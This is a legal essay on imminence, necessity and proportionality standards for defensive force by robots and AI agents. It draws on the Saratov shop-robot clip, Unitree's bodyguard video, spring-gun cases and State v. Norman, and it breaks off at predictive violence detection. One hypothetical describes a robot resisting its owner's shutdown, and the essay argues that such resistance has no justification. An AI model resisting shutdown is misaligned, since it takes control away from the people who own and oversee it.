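# When may a machine use force? Imminence and proportionality standards for defensive action by robots and AI agents

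## What defensive action by a machine means, and what the law asks of a human defender

The question of defensive force by machines is what a robot or software agent may do when a person damages it, steals what it guards, or attacks somebody nearby. A human in that position can rely on the law of self-defence, which permits otherwise criminal force if the defender meets certain conditions. Legislators and judges shaped those conditions for defenders who can be injured or killed and can later explain themselves in court, whereas a robot is legally property. This mismatch hardly mattered for most of the history of robotics, because robots worked behind fences in factories. Now humanoid robots, some of which can kick, stand in shops and perform in museums.

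### The shop robot in Saratov

The question became popular because of an incident at Volga Store, an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov. The shop kept a humanoid robot, which the staff call Syoma, as a "tech consultant" and an attraction for customers. On 31 August 2026 a security camera filmed a customer's encounter with it, and the clip went online the next day. The fullest account is in the Croatian daily Jutarnji list, *Robot u trgovini pokušao udariti kupca koji ga je gurnuo* (2026). The customer seems to offer the robot his hand, and when it does not react, he pushes it. The robot then starts moving its legs and comes towards him with abrupt movements that look very much like attempted kicks. One foot lands on the counter, the robot nearly topples, and two men finally get hold of it. Nobody was hurt, and the customer dodged in time, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报,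 in *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026).

The shop made a joke of the incident, announcing that the robot, Syoma, had "lost control and tried to attack a shopper" and was now undergoing "an emotional reset", while the shopper had left with a scare and perhaps a new iPhone. Guevara (2026), in *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed*, reported more than nine million views on Instagram. Some viewers argued that the robot was defending itself because the customer had pushed it first.

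One rival explanation is that the robot was only trying to stay upright. A two-legged machine balances by constant correction, and after a push it has to shift its weight or move a foot. Open Magazine's *Push a robot, get a kick?* explains that a leg shooting forward to regain balance can look like a kick. This explains a single leg movement well enough, but it fits the rest of the clip poorly. A falling robot of roughly child height has well under a second to place its foot, and Jutarnji list reported a few seconds between the push and the advance, though Open Magazine disagrees and has the robot moving almost immediately. A robot that has recovered its balance also has no need to keep kicking.

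A faulty balance controller could make a robot thrash for longer. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), describes a humanoid robot that flailed during a test in China, knocked over the computer controlling it and stopped only when somebody cut all the power. The entry attributes the flailing to badly tuned algorithms that were trying to rebalance the robot.

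Other viewers suspected a remote operator. Free Press Journal's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* points out that humanoids can run on autonomous software, stored movements, human remote control or a mixture. The video alone cannot show which of these moved Syoma's leg, and nobody has identified an operator.

The shop may also have staged the whole thing. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* traces the clip to what appears to be the shop's own Instagram account, which has many silly videos of the same robot. The reporter thinks the footage is real camera footage and the scene is probably an advertisement, but he admits his evidence is thin. He notes that a woman behind the desk looks entirely unbothered. He also describes an employee in a black shirt who seems to touch the robot's back, possibly pressing a button,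 just before it drops into a fighting stance. That detail is uncertain because Guevara and Open Magazine both say the man who pushed the robot was the one wearing black.

My guess is that somebody triggered a stored fighting routine by button or remote control, which would explain the stance, the repeated kicks and the calm at the counter better than balance recovery does. Nobody has publicly identified the robot's maker, model or control system, although several outlets have guessed that it is Unitree's G1, a small Chinese humanoid. In the first days after the clip spread, the shop had not said whether it showed a fault, an operator controlling the robot or a stunt.

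*Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), the OECD monitor's entry on Saratov, classes the event as an AI incident whether the robot acted autonomously or under remote control. (AI writes the monitor's summaries, and this one lists physical injury as the type of harm, which does not match the press reports.) That approach is reasonable for a regulator counting dangerous robots, but deciding whether the robot *defended itself* requires knowing which explanation is right, because most of the explanations above involve no defence.

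### Unitree's bodyguard

On 21 October 2026, seven weeks after Saratov, Unitree, one of the largest makers of humanoids, released a video advertising the H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian", which it pitches as a machine to "serve and guard" its owner. The robot leaps off a four-metre platform, kicks its way through a scrapyard and raises the front end of a car off a trapped dummy. It also fights off an intruder carrying a stick, disarms a man with a knife and pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car, as Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* recounts. The H2-X builds on the H2, a full-size humanoid that stands about 1.8 metres tall, weighs about 70 kg and lists at $29,900.

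The year before, Unitree had introduced the H2 itself as "born to serve everyone safely and friendly", a slogan quoted in UNN's *Chinese Unitree Robotics unveiled a new bionic humanoid robot*. The new pitch instead mentions an owner and implies that the owner needs protection from someone.

Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian,' sparking discussion on humanoid robots* (2026) reports Unitree's figures for maximum operating time as eight hours for the H2-X and three for the standard H2, though a caption in the video indicates that the eight hours refer to standing. The company addressed force against people only by asking users to operate the robot "safely and in a friendly manner" and advising onlookers to stay two to three metres away. That advice does not fit the job well, because a bodyguard works within arm's reach of the person it protects and often of bystanders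 too.

As Landymore noted in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (2026), it is unclear whether the robot in Unitree's video acts by itself, follows a human operator or runs through programmed moves, and whether it could determine when to step in without an order. Press accounts of the launch mention no rule from Unitree about what counts as a threat, how hard the robot may hit, or what makes it stop. One scene suggests why such a rule is needed. The robot dives to save a child, played by a dummy, from a slowly moving car, and the impact sends the dummy flying onto the pavement. In a real incident that involved no rescue, a humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial-arts show at a Chinese museum, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

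Unitree, a large manufacturer, now presents fighting off human attackers as a use for its robots. The H2-X may not reach the public soon, since Unitree has announced no price or sales plan and TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* calls a general sale unlikely.

### Defence, reflex and malfunction

*Defensive action* means anything a system does to stop a person from damaging or harming the system itself, property or someone else. It ranges from stepping back to striking. Stepping back or sounding an alarm rarely troubles anyone. Stronger actions fall into three grades. A system *resists* when it does not give way, as when a robot plants its feet against someone trying to tip it over. It *obstructs* when it blocks what a person is trying to do, for instance by standing in a doorway. It *harms* when it injures a person or that person's interests. The H2-X video shows at least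 two of these grades. Shielding somebody from an attacker is obstruction, and beating back a man with a stick would very likely be harm if the man were real.

The words "or that person's interests" are there to cover systems that can defend something without a body. *Embodied AI* is an AI system that controls a body, such as a humanoid, a delivery robot or a driverless car. A *software agent* is an AI system that has no body and acts through accounts, tools and networks. It can resist a person by refusing to hand over a file, obstruct them by locking them out of an account, or harm them by sending an employer their private letters. Self-defence law developed around bodily force, so the report covers embodied AI first and takes most of its cases from there.

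A movement that hurts somebody is a defensive act only if the system registered what a person was doing as a threat and selected the movement to counter that threat. The system does not need to be angry or conscious. The test is what the software responded to, which an engineer with the logs could in principle check.

A *reflex* lacks that cause. A balance controller responds to a force on the shoulder in the same way whether a person or a falling shelf supplies it. A rough test for Saratov is therefore whether the robot's leg would still have moved if a shelf had supplied the force instead of the customer. If so, the robot was not defending itself against anybody. In a *malfunction*, the system does something its designers never meant it to do, as when the H1 thrashed until somebody cut the power.

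Some cases are neither. During another test in China, a G1 that was copying a human's motions in real time kicked an engineer, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). The monitor describes the robots as malfunctioning, but the G1 may have copied a movement accurately while the engineer was standing in the way. And if an employee in Saratov did press a button, the kick was the employee's act and the robot was the instrument.

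Criminal law draws a similar distinction for humans. A man whose arm flies out during a seizure and breaks someone's nose has neither committed an assault nor defended himself, because he has not acted in the legal sense. Asking whether a blow was necessary or too hard makes sense only if somebody, or something, selected it.

A robot programmed to kick whenever it is pushed falls between malfunction and defensive action. It works as its manufacturer designed it, and the kick serves a defensive purpose. But it resembles a trap more than a guard, because the manufacturer chose that purpose months earlier and nothing in the robot assesses the person in front of it.

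### The conditions of self-defence

Legal systems differ in the wording and details of their rules, but five conditions recur. A bar fight can illustrate them. A man swings a bottle at another drinker's head, and the drinker punches him.

The drinker may use defensive force only against an unlawful threat, meaning harm that the other person has no right to inflict. A suspect, for example, may not punch a police officer who is making a lawful arrest with lawful force. But the attacker need not be blameworthy. If the man with the bottle is severely deluded, his attack is still unlawful and the drinker may fend it off. The law also permits people to defend others and, within tighter limits, property.

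Imminence is the condition that the threatened harm is about to happen. Harm is imminent when a man is swinging a bottle at someone, but not when he promises to come back with one next week. Once he has put the bottle down, the danger has passed and force against him is retaliation.

The force must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful action would have averted the threat. If the drinker could have stopped the blow by catching the man's wrist, without added risk to himself, the punch was not necessary. Jurisdictions disagree about whether he must also consider walking away.

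Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the harm averted, even when nothing milder would have worked. For example, someone who can stop a stranger from flicking his ear only by stabbing the stranger must put up with the flick. The strictest rules apply to *deadly force*, which is force intended or likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. The law generally reserves it for threats of comparable gravity.

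Finally, the defender's belief must be reasonable. The drinker must have believed that he needed to use the force, and had good grounds for believing it. This condition protects people who make sensible mistakes. If the bottle turns out to be a rubber stage prop, the punch can still be lawful, provided that an ordinary person in that bar would have taken it for glass. Jurisdictions differ on how good the grounds must be and on how they treat a defender whose mistake was honest but foolish.

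A defender who meets all five conditions has a *justification*, a legal ground that makes an otherwise criminal act permissible. An *excuse* works differently. It leaves the act wrong and lifts the blame from the person who did it. The deluded man with the bottle may have an excuse; he certainly has no justification. The difference has consequences for everyone else in the bar. Bystanders may help a justified defender, and the person on the receiving end of justified force has no right to hit back. Against an attacker who is merely excused, the victim may fight and bystanders may join in. (The border is not perfectly clean. Some theorists class the defender who makes a reasonable mistake as excused, on the ground that his victim did nothing wrong.)

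For machines, justification is a more useful idea than excuse. Excuse concerns whether to blame somebody, and nobody proposes to put a shop robot on trial. Justification concerns the act, so one can ask whether a robot's kick was permissible without first deciding whether the robot is any kind of person. But if Syoma's kick had been justified, then under the usual rules the customer would have had no right to kick back, and the two men who grabbed the robot would have been interfering with a lawful defence. Few people who watched the clip can have seen those two men as wrongdoers. That reaction is not a legal argument, but it does indicate how much the humans nearby would have to accept if machines had a defensive right.

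### One shop, four encounters

A simplified shop example lets us test the conditions without the uncertainties of Saratov. The robot is a humanoid weighing 35 kg, about the same as the G1, which Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree* lists at around 132 cm tall, with a trotting speed above two metres a second. The choice is realistic because Unitree has built roughly 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since May 2024, according to its founder, Wang Xingxing, as quoted by Global Times. In this example, the robot's own software selects its movements, no operator is steering it, and it is working as designed, none of which anyone could establish about Syoma.

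In version A, a customer shoves the robot. If he had shoved a shop assistant, he would have committed a minor assault, and the assistant could have pushed him off. Shoving the robot threatens only a piece of equipment. Imminence is also hard to show, because the shove is over in an instant and there is nothing left to avert unless a second one is coming. Necessity is hard to show too, because the robot is mobile enough to step back instead of using force.

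In version B, a thief takes stock from a shelf and heads for the door. The threat is plainly unlawful and is happening now, and force may even be the only way to stop him. Proportionality is harder to satisfy, since a 35 kg machine that trips or tackles a running man to save a phone can break his bones.

In Version C, a man is attacking a customer. If the attack is what it looks like, a human bystander could lawfully step in, with considerable force if the man had a knife. The robot would have difficulty meeting the requirement of reasonable belief, because its software has to tell an attack from horseplay between friends, a security guard holding a shoplifter, or a rescue. A second H2-X watching the rescue in Unitree's own video would have some reason to classify it as an assault, because the first robot hurls itself at a child.

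In version D, the owner reaches for the robot's off switch. The first condition, an unlawful threat, is not met, because the robot belongs to her and she may turn it off whenever she likes. Without an unlawful threat, it does not matter how imminent the shutdown is or how gently the robot responds. The milder grades of defensive action matter more in this version than in the others. Kicking the owner would be plainly wrong, but a robot that only turns its back so that she cannot reach the switch has also resisted her. The robot may not know that she is the owner, since a thief who wanted to carry it off would reach for the same switch.

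## Whose interest is defended, and force set up in advance

Legally, the Saratov robot could not have been defending itself, whatever made its leg move, because a robot is property and an attack on it is a wrong against its owner. Knightscope, a Californian company that makes wheeled security robots, treats attacks on its machines as wrongs against the company. It owns the robots and leases them to clients, and it often pursues felony charges when somebody damages one, according to Slashdot's *Should We Be Allowed To Kick Robots?*, which quotes a 2019 Wired article.

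The wording of self-defence statutes leads to the same result. The Model Penal Code, a template published by the American Law Institute in 1962 and borrowed from by many US states, gives the right of self-protection to an "actor". In the text that Open Casebook reprints, that word covers natural persons and, where relevant, corporations and associations. So the company that runs a shop can be an actor, but its robot cannot. If anything justifies the robot's use of force against a man who is damaging it, it is the company's right to protect its goods.

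Froomkin and Colangelo, in *Self-Defense Against Robots*, study the reverse case, in which a human uses force on a robot, such as a landowner shooting down a trespassing drone. The landowner's mistake would destroy property, but a robot that uses force wrongly may injure a person.

### Goods, users and strangers

A robot might use force to protect property, its user or a stranger. The natural starting point is what the law would let a human do in each case.

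Property gets the least protection. Under section 3.06 of the code, a person may use force when he believes it is immediately necessary to stop someone from trespassing on land, or from interfering with or taking movable goods. The goods may be in his own possession or in that of someone he is acting to protect, so a human guard may defend a shop's stock. He must first ask the other person to stop, unless asking would be useless, dangerous, or too late to prevent substantial damage. If a thief has already taken something, the guard may use force to take it back at once or in fresh pursuit. Deadly force is almost never allowed to protect goods alone.

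The code is more permissive about defending people, and it does not distinguish between a user and a stranger. Section 3.05 lets anyone use force to protect a third person if three conditions hold: the rescuer would be entitled to use the same force if he were the one threatened; the person he is protecting would be entitled to use it too, on the facts as the rescuer believes them to be; and the rescuer believes that he needs to step in. A paid bodyguard therefore has no more right to hit people than a passer-by has. Unitree advertises the H2-X as guarding its owner, but buying a bodyguard gives the owner no additional right to use force. The idea of guarding an owner can even mislead, because if the owner starts a fight and the other man hits back lawfully, a guard who knows this and joins in on the owner's side is helping the aggressor.

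California's older rules are much the same. Section 693 of its Penal Code allows resistance sufficient to prevent an offence against oneself or one's family, or an illegal attempt "by force" to take or injure property in one's lawful possession. Section 694 extends this to any other person who comes to the victim's aid. A separate provision lets a merchant use a reasonable amount of non-deadly force to detain a suspected shoplifter. All of these rules presuppose a human being who is present, sees what is happening and decides to act.

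### The spring-gun cases

Long before robots, owners used devices to protect what they could not watch themselves. A *protective device* is a mechanism set up in advance to guard property, such as a fence, an alarm or broken glass along a wall. The most extreme is the spring gun, a firearm rigged to shoot whoever trips its wire.

In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), an English court refused damages to a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood and accidentally trod on a wire. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) describes the strong protest that followed. In 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or cause grievous injury, except in a dwelling house at night. American courts never accepted *Ilott* in full, and two of the convictions that Bohlen and Burns collected involved small shops.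 One man was convicted of manslaughter after a gun he had rigged to guard a soft-drink stand, which contained less than six dollars' worth of property, killed a seventeen-year-old burglar. In Virginia, a spring gun on a store door killed a policeman who was trying the door, and the court upheld a murder conviction.

The best-known case is *Katko v. Briney*, decided by the Iowa Supreme Court in 1971. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) recounts the facts. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that had been broken into repeatedly for about ten years. After boarding it up and posting no-trespassing signs failed, they secured a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but Bertha got him to lower it to the legs. They posted no warning about the gun. Five weeks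 later Marvin Katko, who collected old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and was shot, losing part of his shin bone. Katko knew he had no right to be there and had pleaded guilty to larceny. He still won $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, because the court valued human safety above property rights and would not accept potentially deadly traps in an unoccupied house.

*Katko* was a claim for damages, while *People v. Ceballos* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of California, dealt with criminal guilt. After a thief stole some of his tools and he then found pry marks on his garage door, Don Ceballos mounted a loaded pistol inside that would fire when the door opened a few inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys came back to the garage, and the pistol shot the elder, who was sixteen, in the face. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot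 the boy himself if he had been at home, and that he could do with a trap gun whatever he could lawfully do in person. Several American courts had accepted the second claim.

The Californian judges unanimously rejected this rule for criminal cases. They reasoned that deadly devices endanger children, firefighters and police officers, who may have innocent or urgent reasons to open a door. A person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but these devices are "without mercy or discretion". And if the owner goes free whenever the victim turns out to be a dangerous felon, his guilt depends on who happens to walk in. The judges added that Ceballos would have lost even under the rule he wanted, because nobody was at home, so the burglary threatened nobody's life.

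Bohlen and Burns had already pointed out that a device, unlike an owner or "his deputy", cannot tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose how much force the particular intrusion calls for, or give the warning that a human must usually give first. They still approved of barbed wire and spiked railings, which cannot do these things either. The injuries are slight, and people can see the spikes or know to expect them, so the barrier works mostly by deterring people.

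Section 3.06(5) of the Model Penal Code takes a similar position. It extends the defence of property to a device on three conditions. The device must be neither designed to cause death or serious bodily injury nor known to create a substantial risk of either. Using it must be reasonable in the circumstances as the owner believes them to be. Finally, either the device must be one that people customarily use for the purpose, or the owner must take reasonable care to warn probable intruders about it.

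States have adapted this rule. Tennessee's version, in Counsel Stack's *Tenn. Code Ann. § 39-11-616*, keeps all three conditions and adds that they do not affect the law on guard animals. Texas drops the condition about custom or notice and, in FindLaw's *Texas Penal Code*, judges reasonableness by what the owner reasonably believes "when he installs the device". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306* acknowledges that a permitted device may cause discomfort or injury, within strict limits.

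It covers only property, though. The code has no matching provision for devices that protect people, perhaps because nobody in 1962 could build one that recognised an attack on a person.

### How much of this applies to a robot

Meyerowitz treats *Katko* as a guide to whether owners may use security robots to seriously injure thieves. The comparison is good, but it relies on several similarities, some stronger than others.

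Ceballos decided on 13 May what would happen to whoever opened his garage on 15 May. A shop owner who buys a robot that tackles thieves also decides on force before any thief appears, although less completely, since the software still has to apply the policy to a particular person. Ceballos wired up his own pistol, but the shop owner often will not have chosen the robot's policy, because the manufacturer wrote it and can change it with an update. This makes the Texas test hard to apply, because it is unclear whether she "installs the device" on the day the robot arrives or again with every new version of its software.

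The courts' objection that a device cannot judge who has come in is weaker against a robot with cameras, which might well distinguish a firefighter in full kit from a boy with a crowbar and could check whether anyone else was in the building. But a shop is harder to guard than a locked garage. Whoever set off Ceballos's pistol had removed a lock first, while a shop is open to everyone, so the robot must identify a thief by conduct alone. The strength of the objection depends on how often the software gets this wrong.

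The complaint about warnings does not apply to robots, because a robot can talk and so can make the request to stop that section 3.06 requires of a human. It can also call for help, which is about all that Knightscope's K5 does when someone attacks it. Reason (2017) describes a drunk man knocking one over outside the company's headquarters. The robot sounded its siren, and a Knightscope vice president ran out and caught the man. Unlike a bullet, a robot can also stop partway through a response, although a heavy humanoid can do little to stop once it has thrown itself at somebody.

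In the phrase "mercy or discretion", discretion means fitting the response to the situation, and software can do some of that. Mercy means holding back from force that one is entitled to use, as when an owner with a lawful shot sees a frightened teenager and lowers the gun. Designers could make a robot hold back from using force against whole classes of people, such as children or anyone running away. It might do so more reliably than an angry owner like Briney, who said he had set the shotgun because he was "mad and tired of being tormented". It is much harder to know whether the robot would hold back in a situation its designers never imagined.

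Luck becomes less of a worry as the robot gets better at telling visitors apart, but some worry remains because an owner who has gone home cannot know whom the robot will meet. Section 3.06(5) sensibly makes her justification depend on the device she set up rather than on the character of the person it happened to catch.

One reason in *Ceballos* was that the burglary threatened nobody, since nobody was there. That reason doesn't depend on perception, so it applies fully to robots. If a human night guard had been in the garage, the burglar might have attacked him, and the guard could then have defended his own life, with deadly force if necessary. A robot has no life to defend, so the case for using force is weaker for a robot alone on the premises than for the human guard it replaces.

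The spring-gun cases strongly support keeping the ban on devices that risk death or serious injury, because that ban rests on the value of life compared with goods. They do not show that a robot guarding property may never touch anyone. The abilities a robot has and a spring gun lacks are better treated as a source of extra duties than as a reason to relax the rule. If a robot can ask a thief to stop, it should have to do so before it does anything rougher.

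### On whose authority

If a robot has no right of its own to use force, it must rely on a human's right to defend, an arrangement called *delegated defence*. Defenders of spring guns made an early version of this argument, which a criminal-law treatise sets out in *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*. They said that if the law lets a householder use deadly force, it should not matter whether he does so in person or through his "agent", the gun. A device also stops the intruder before any confrontation begins, which matters a great deal to someone old or infirm. This consideration is more persuasive for a robot that can block a doorway and phone the police than it was for a spring gun.

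Self-defence law depends on what the defender believes when he uses force, but an owner asleep at home has no belief about the man in her shop. The law can instead consider what she believed when she set up the machine, as section 3.06(5) does. Another option is to have a human decide at the time. In 2016, Dallas police officers decided to kill a gunman with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. The law-review article *Policing Police Robots* examines the episode, and Bigda's *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards* compares the robot to an officer's handgun.

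Private robots that patrol by themselves do not fit that comparison. Bigda, then a law student, argued that under existing law a human must still authorise force, and that such robots probably could not detain suspects or intervene in fights without direct human input unless legislatures changed the rules. The post cites no statute for this, and there may not be one. An article quoted on the law professor Ryan Calo's page found no laws that seemed to regulate robots using non-lethal force, and Calo, in *Can artificial intelligence identify guns fast enough to stop violence?*, expected any prohibition to come from a state or city rather than Congress. Without special rules, the ordinary law of assault and self-defence applies. That supports Bigda's conclusion that the authority has to come from a human, but it does not settle whether a human can give it in advance.

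Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, examined armed security robots in *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017). The word "private" matters because police officers have statutory powers to arrest people and use force, while a private guard mostly has the rights of any other citizen, plus whatever authority the owner of the premises can give him. The owner could not give a robot guard more authority than that.

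It is also unclear who is responsible when a robot uses too much force. Bigda discusses a 300-pound Knightscope robot that knocked over a toddler in a shopping mall, and treats the collision as a malfunction that was the manufacturer's fault. Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot works properly and still hits too hard. Delegated defence suggests asking who chose the force. A client who switches on a "tackle" setting is in much the same position as Briney with his shotgun. If the manufacturer ships the robot with tackling permanently switched on, it has made that choice for the client. Both may be liable if the client knew what the robot would do and used it anyway.

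### The thief and the off switch

In version B of the shop example, the right to resist the thief belongs to the shop, and a human assistant can exercise it on the shop's behalf. The shop can use the robot only if the conditions for devices are met. Humanoid guards are not yet customary, so the shop would need at least a clear notice at the entrance. It also could not use a robot that it knew posed a substantial risk of serious injury, which probably rules out having it tackle a running man.

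Blocking the door is gentler, but it may confine the thief and any customers behind him. Section 3.06(4) allows confinement only if the person responsible takes all reasonable measures to end it as soon as the property is safe. It is also doubtful that a machine may chase the thief down the street. A human may retake goods in fresh pursuit, but the rule on devices refers to protecting property "from entry or trespass", not to retaking it.

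Makers of security robots have so far avoided these questions. FindLaw notes that they designed the robots without the ability to detain, restrain or use force against anyone, and suggests pairing the robots with a human guard to catch shoplifters. This division of labour makes sense for version B. The robot can speak to the thief, film him and raise the alarm, and a person can decide whether to use force.

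Version D involves no unlawful threat, even on a close reading of the code, which defines unlawful force roughly as force directed at a person without that person's consent that amounts to a crime or a civil wrong. Pressing a robot's off switch is not force against a person. It is not trespass against goods either, because the robot belongs to the owner, who may even sell it for parts or have it crushed. Delegated defence does not justify resistance either, because any authority the robot had to use force came from the owner, and she withdraws it when she reaches for the switch.

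A shop that rents a robot from a leasing company may normally turn it off but may not smash it. Smashing it would wrong the leasing company rather than the robot.

A robot might resist because its software classes every shutdown as an attack. A human who made the equivalent error would be mistaken about the law, and section 3.09 of the code denies the justification to people who make that kind of mistake. Mistaking the owner for a thief is a mistake of fact, which the law treats more leniently. If the person at the switch really is a thief, the threat is unlawful and the shop may protect its robot as it would any other stock. A passcode for ordinary shutdown would protect the robot without a struggle. The emergency stop should have no passcode, because a bystander may need it when the robot is hurting somebody.

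An awkward variation on version D has the robot standing between a customer and an attacker when the owner reaches for the switch because she wants the attacker to get through. Now there is an unlawful threat, but it is aimed at the customer. Another customer could lawfully hold the owner's arm. The robot could hardly get authority to do the same from the owner, and the device rule gives it none because it covers only property.

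## Imminence and necessity: when force may begin

A robot authorised by a shop to protect a customer still needs a rule about when to start using force. Without one, it could use force on a man who might have walked past, or wait until the customer is already hurt. Self-defence law sets the starting point by two conditions, imminence and necessity, but legal systems disagree about how the two relate.

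### Three formulas

The traditional common-law rule, which most American states have kept in some form, requires both imminence and necessity. The Illinois statute quoted in Allhoff's *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) allows a person to use force when he reasonably believes it necessary to defend himself or somebody else against "such other's imminent use of unlawful force". In this statute, "imminent" describes the attack. In *State of North Carolina v. Judy Ann Laws Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina used a law dictionary's definition of the word as "immediate danger, such as must be instantly met", and which the defender cannot guard against by calling for help or for the protection of the law. The second half of that definition concerns necessity, which helps explain why the two conditions are so hard to separate.

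Section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, lets a person use force when he believes it is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against unlawful force by the other person "on the present occasion". The attack need not be imminent, as long as he believes he must act now. The drafters chose this wording deliberately. Their commentary gives the example of an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements, whom the defender may disable now if that is the only way to avoid facing overwhelming numbers later. The commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §703-304*, the state's version of the rule, adds that the defender need not wait for his assailant to load a gun.

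Section 32 of Germany's Criminal Code covers defensive action "necessary to avert an imminent unlawful attack on oneself or another", as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Self-defence*. The German word for "imminent" here is *gegenwärtig*, literally "present", as quoted in Hefendehl (2024), *Die Notwehr*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in BGH (2002) that a merely subjective fear of an attack about to begin does not create a right of self-defence. At most, the rules on mistaken self-defence apply. The Swiss provision, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), is more explicit about timing and covers anyone "unlawfully attacked or threatened with imminent attack".

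A statute's wording does not always determine how strict a court will be. Ferzan notes in *Defending Imminence* that states with the "immediately necessary" formula have typically imposed a tighter time limit in practice, although its drafters meant to loosen the limit.

### The sleeping husband

*State v. Norman* is the standard hard case on imminence. Judy Norman's husband of almost twenty-five years beat her, burned her with cigarettes, forced her into prostitution and sometimes made her eat pet food. She left several times, and each time he found her and brought her back. In June 1985 the abuse got worse. Sheriff's deputies came to the house but said they could not arrest him without a warrant, and she was afraid he would kill her if she filed a complaint. She took an overdose, and he told the paramedics to let her die. The next day he followed her into a social services office, where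 she was applying for benefits, and made her go home with him. That evening, while he slept, she carried her grandchild to her mother's house, came back with a pistol and shot him three times in the back of the head.

A jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter and the judge sentenced her to six years. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been allowed to consider self-defence, but the Supreme Court of North Carolina reversed that decision. The majority reasoned that her husband had been asleep for some time and that she had "ample time and opportunity" to use other means. Expert witnesses had testified that she believed her death was inevitable, but the majority held that believing something would happen eventually was different from believing it was about to happen. Justice Martin dissented, arguing that imminence depended on the whole situation as well as on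 measurable time, and that a woman who felt unsafe even while her husband slept could reasonably see the next attack as imminent. Seven years later, in *State v. Grant*, the court declined to overrule *Norman*.

The formulas give different results here. If the attack itself must be imminent, Norman could hardly claim self-defence against a sleeping man. Ferzan argues that the Model Penal Code's "immediately necessary" standard would at least have let a jury decide whether she had to act that evening. She might still have lost, because the supreme court also found no evidence that her husband had ever inflicted a life-threatening injury. Judges can also read the code's formula strictly. In *State v. Schroeder*, a Nebraska prisoner stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened to assault him during the night. Nebraska's statute follows the code, but the majority refused to let the jury consider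 self-defence. The dissent answered that nobody can stay awake all night, every night, waiting for an attack.

German law handles a case like this through excuse instead of justification. In BGH (2003), on the killing of an extremely violent "family tyrant", the court looked to the rule on excusing necessity, under which a continuing danger can be enough. *Women Who Kill Their Abusive Intimate Partners in Non-Confrontational Circumstances* (2024) reports that other jurisdictions have done more to accommodate such defendants. In Maryland, according to *Clear and Present Danger* (2017), an abused woman who hired a killer could argue imperfect self-defence, a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter.

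### Two readings of imminence

On one reading, imminence matters only as evidence that force is necessary because the defender has no alternatives left. When an attack is days away, the defender usually has time to escape or call the police.

Allhoff supports this reading with an imagined case. Albert is hiking in a remote area with a pistol when he meets Bertha, who has long wanted to kill him. She is about to push him into a pit that he cannot climb out of, where he will die of exposure in two days. His death is not imminent, but if he waits until it is, he will already be in the pit and shooting Bertha will not save him. The legal scholar Paul Robinson had earlier imagined a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his captive in a week, and who brings food every morning. The captive could kill the kidnapper on any of those mornings and escape, and it seems perverse to make him wait for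 the last one.

On this reading, courts could reach the result in *Norman* without mentioning imminence, by saying that the defendant had already left the house with her grandchild and could have stayed away. Allhoff is unsure that her claim should fail, and the record supports that doubt because leaving had not worked before. Still, arguing about whether she had alternatives is more useful than arguing about whether a sleeping man can be an imminent threat.

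Ferzan defends the other reading, on which imminence is a condition in its own right. She calls it the *actus reus* of aggression. In criminal law, the *actus reus* is the outward act that a crime requires in addition to a guilty mind. Her best argument is a hypothetical case in which a man is having an affair with his friend's wife. The husband is jealous, always armed and quick to draw his gun. His wife will eventually confess, and he will then shoot the lover, who will be too slow to stop him. If necessity is all that matters, the lover may kill the husband today, while the husband suspects nothing and has no wish to hurt anyone.

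Most people will find that conclusion hard to accept. Ferzan argues that self-defence is a response to aggression, and the husband has not committed any. She compares the lover to the shipwrecked sailors in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), who killed and ate a dying cabin boy. They may have needed to kill him to survive, but he was not threatening them, so they were not defending themselves.

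Allhoff replies that the lover would nearly always have another option, such as moving to another state. If he had none, Allhoff accepts that he may shoot. This is consistent, but it is a hard conclusion to accept. Ferzan has less trouble with the cases on the other side. Kidnapping is an attack that continues as long as the captive is held, so the captive need not wait for a second attack. She thinks the same may be true of Judy Norman. If Norman could not leave, she was a hostage, and that alone could justify deadly force.

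The pit case does not refute Ferzan either, because Bertha is attacking Albert when she moves to push him, however long he takes to die. Allhoff concedes that this interpretation is plausible, though he prefers his own. Even the man leaving to fetch reinforcements has taken a step towards an attack. The aggressor has already done something in the cases where early force seems right, but not in the case where it seems wrong. The better requirement is therefore an act of aggression, even if the harm is not seconds away.

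### Forecasts of violence

The choice between these readings matters more for a machine that predicts violence than for a human guard. Such a machine might monitor a shop's cameras and flag a man as likely to hit somebody within ten minutes, or scan a customer's messages and predict that an assault will happen on Friday.

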